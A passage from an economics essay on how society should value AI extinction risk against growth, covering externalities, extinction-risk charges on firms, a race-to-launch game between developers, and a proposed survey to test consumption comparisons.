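This failure would exist even if nobody compared their consumption with anyone else's, and it is almost certainly much larger than the comparison effect. With a weight of 0.5 on other people's consumption, the planner values safety at $66 trillion instead of $33 trillion, a factor of two. The harm to others changes the value by a factor of thousands.

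The comparison effect would still matter if a government corrected the larger failure by charging firms for the risk of extinction. Firms would have to pay before launch, because nobody could sue after an extinction. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the charge would be $330 billion based on what Americans individually pay for safety, and $660 billion if the comparison effect had a weight of 0.5.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would then do more damage. Firms that don't bear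 all of the damage don't follow this policy. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps but generally doesn't fully correct the problem. The disasters in this model fall short of extinction, but the market failure has the same cause.

Low spending on AI safety doesn't show that people accept the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even with logarithmic utility. A firm that makes its AI safer protects billions of people who don't pay it for that protection, so it would spend too little even if they all wanted more safety.

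### Statements about everyone's future

Surveys and public appeals come closer to the planner's problem, because they can be about growth and risk for everyone at once. But most report beliefs or priorities without asking what people would give up. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10 percent. This doesn't mean the researchers find such a risk acceptable, since some may keep working because they hope to reduce it or think others would build the technology anyway. In 2023, many AI scientists signed a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they didn't specify how much growth it would be worth giving up.

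In 2026, staff and executives of AI companies went further and appealed for a coordinated slowdown. Their appeal resembles the earlier vote to limit everyone's consumption, in which people support a rule that none of them would follow alone. But rivalry between firms is enough to explain the appeal.

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, and the first to launch takes all of it. If they launch together, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth $50 billion. If both wait a year, their chances stay the same and AI becomes safer, which each firm values at $10 billion. If only one waits, it loses the market and the other firm's launch creates the danger anyway. Each firm acting alone will therefore launch now, although both would sign an agreement to wait. This problem can arise even if nobody cares about a neighbour's consumption.

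Other possible explanations are that employees care about the strangers their work puts at risk, and that executives of a leading firm welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead. It would help to know what the same people would want if there were only one developer. Those motivated only by rivalry would then see no need for an outside agreement, but those who think growth is worth less because people compare themselves with one another would still have a reason to want less risk taken for the sake of growth.

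Researchers could test more directly whether people compare their consumption with others' by asking two survey questions. The first is what risk of death people would accept to double their own consumption while everyone else's stayed the same. The second is what risk they would accept if everyone's consumption doubled and each person independently faced that same risk. With logarithmic utility and the value of life used earlier, people with η = 0.5 would accept a 10 percent risk in the first case and 5.5 percent in the second. People who do not make such comparisons would give the same answer to both questions, unless they cared about other people's gains or deaths. Researchers would have to measure that concern separately before attributing a gap between the answers to comparison.
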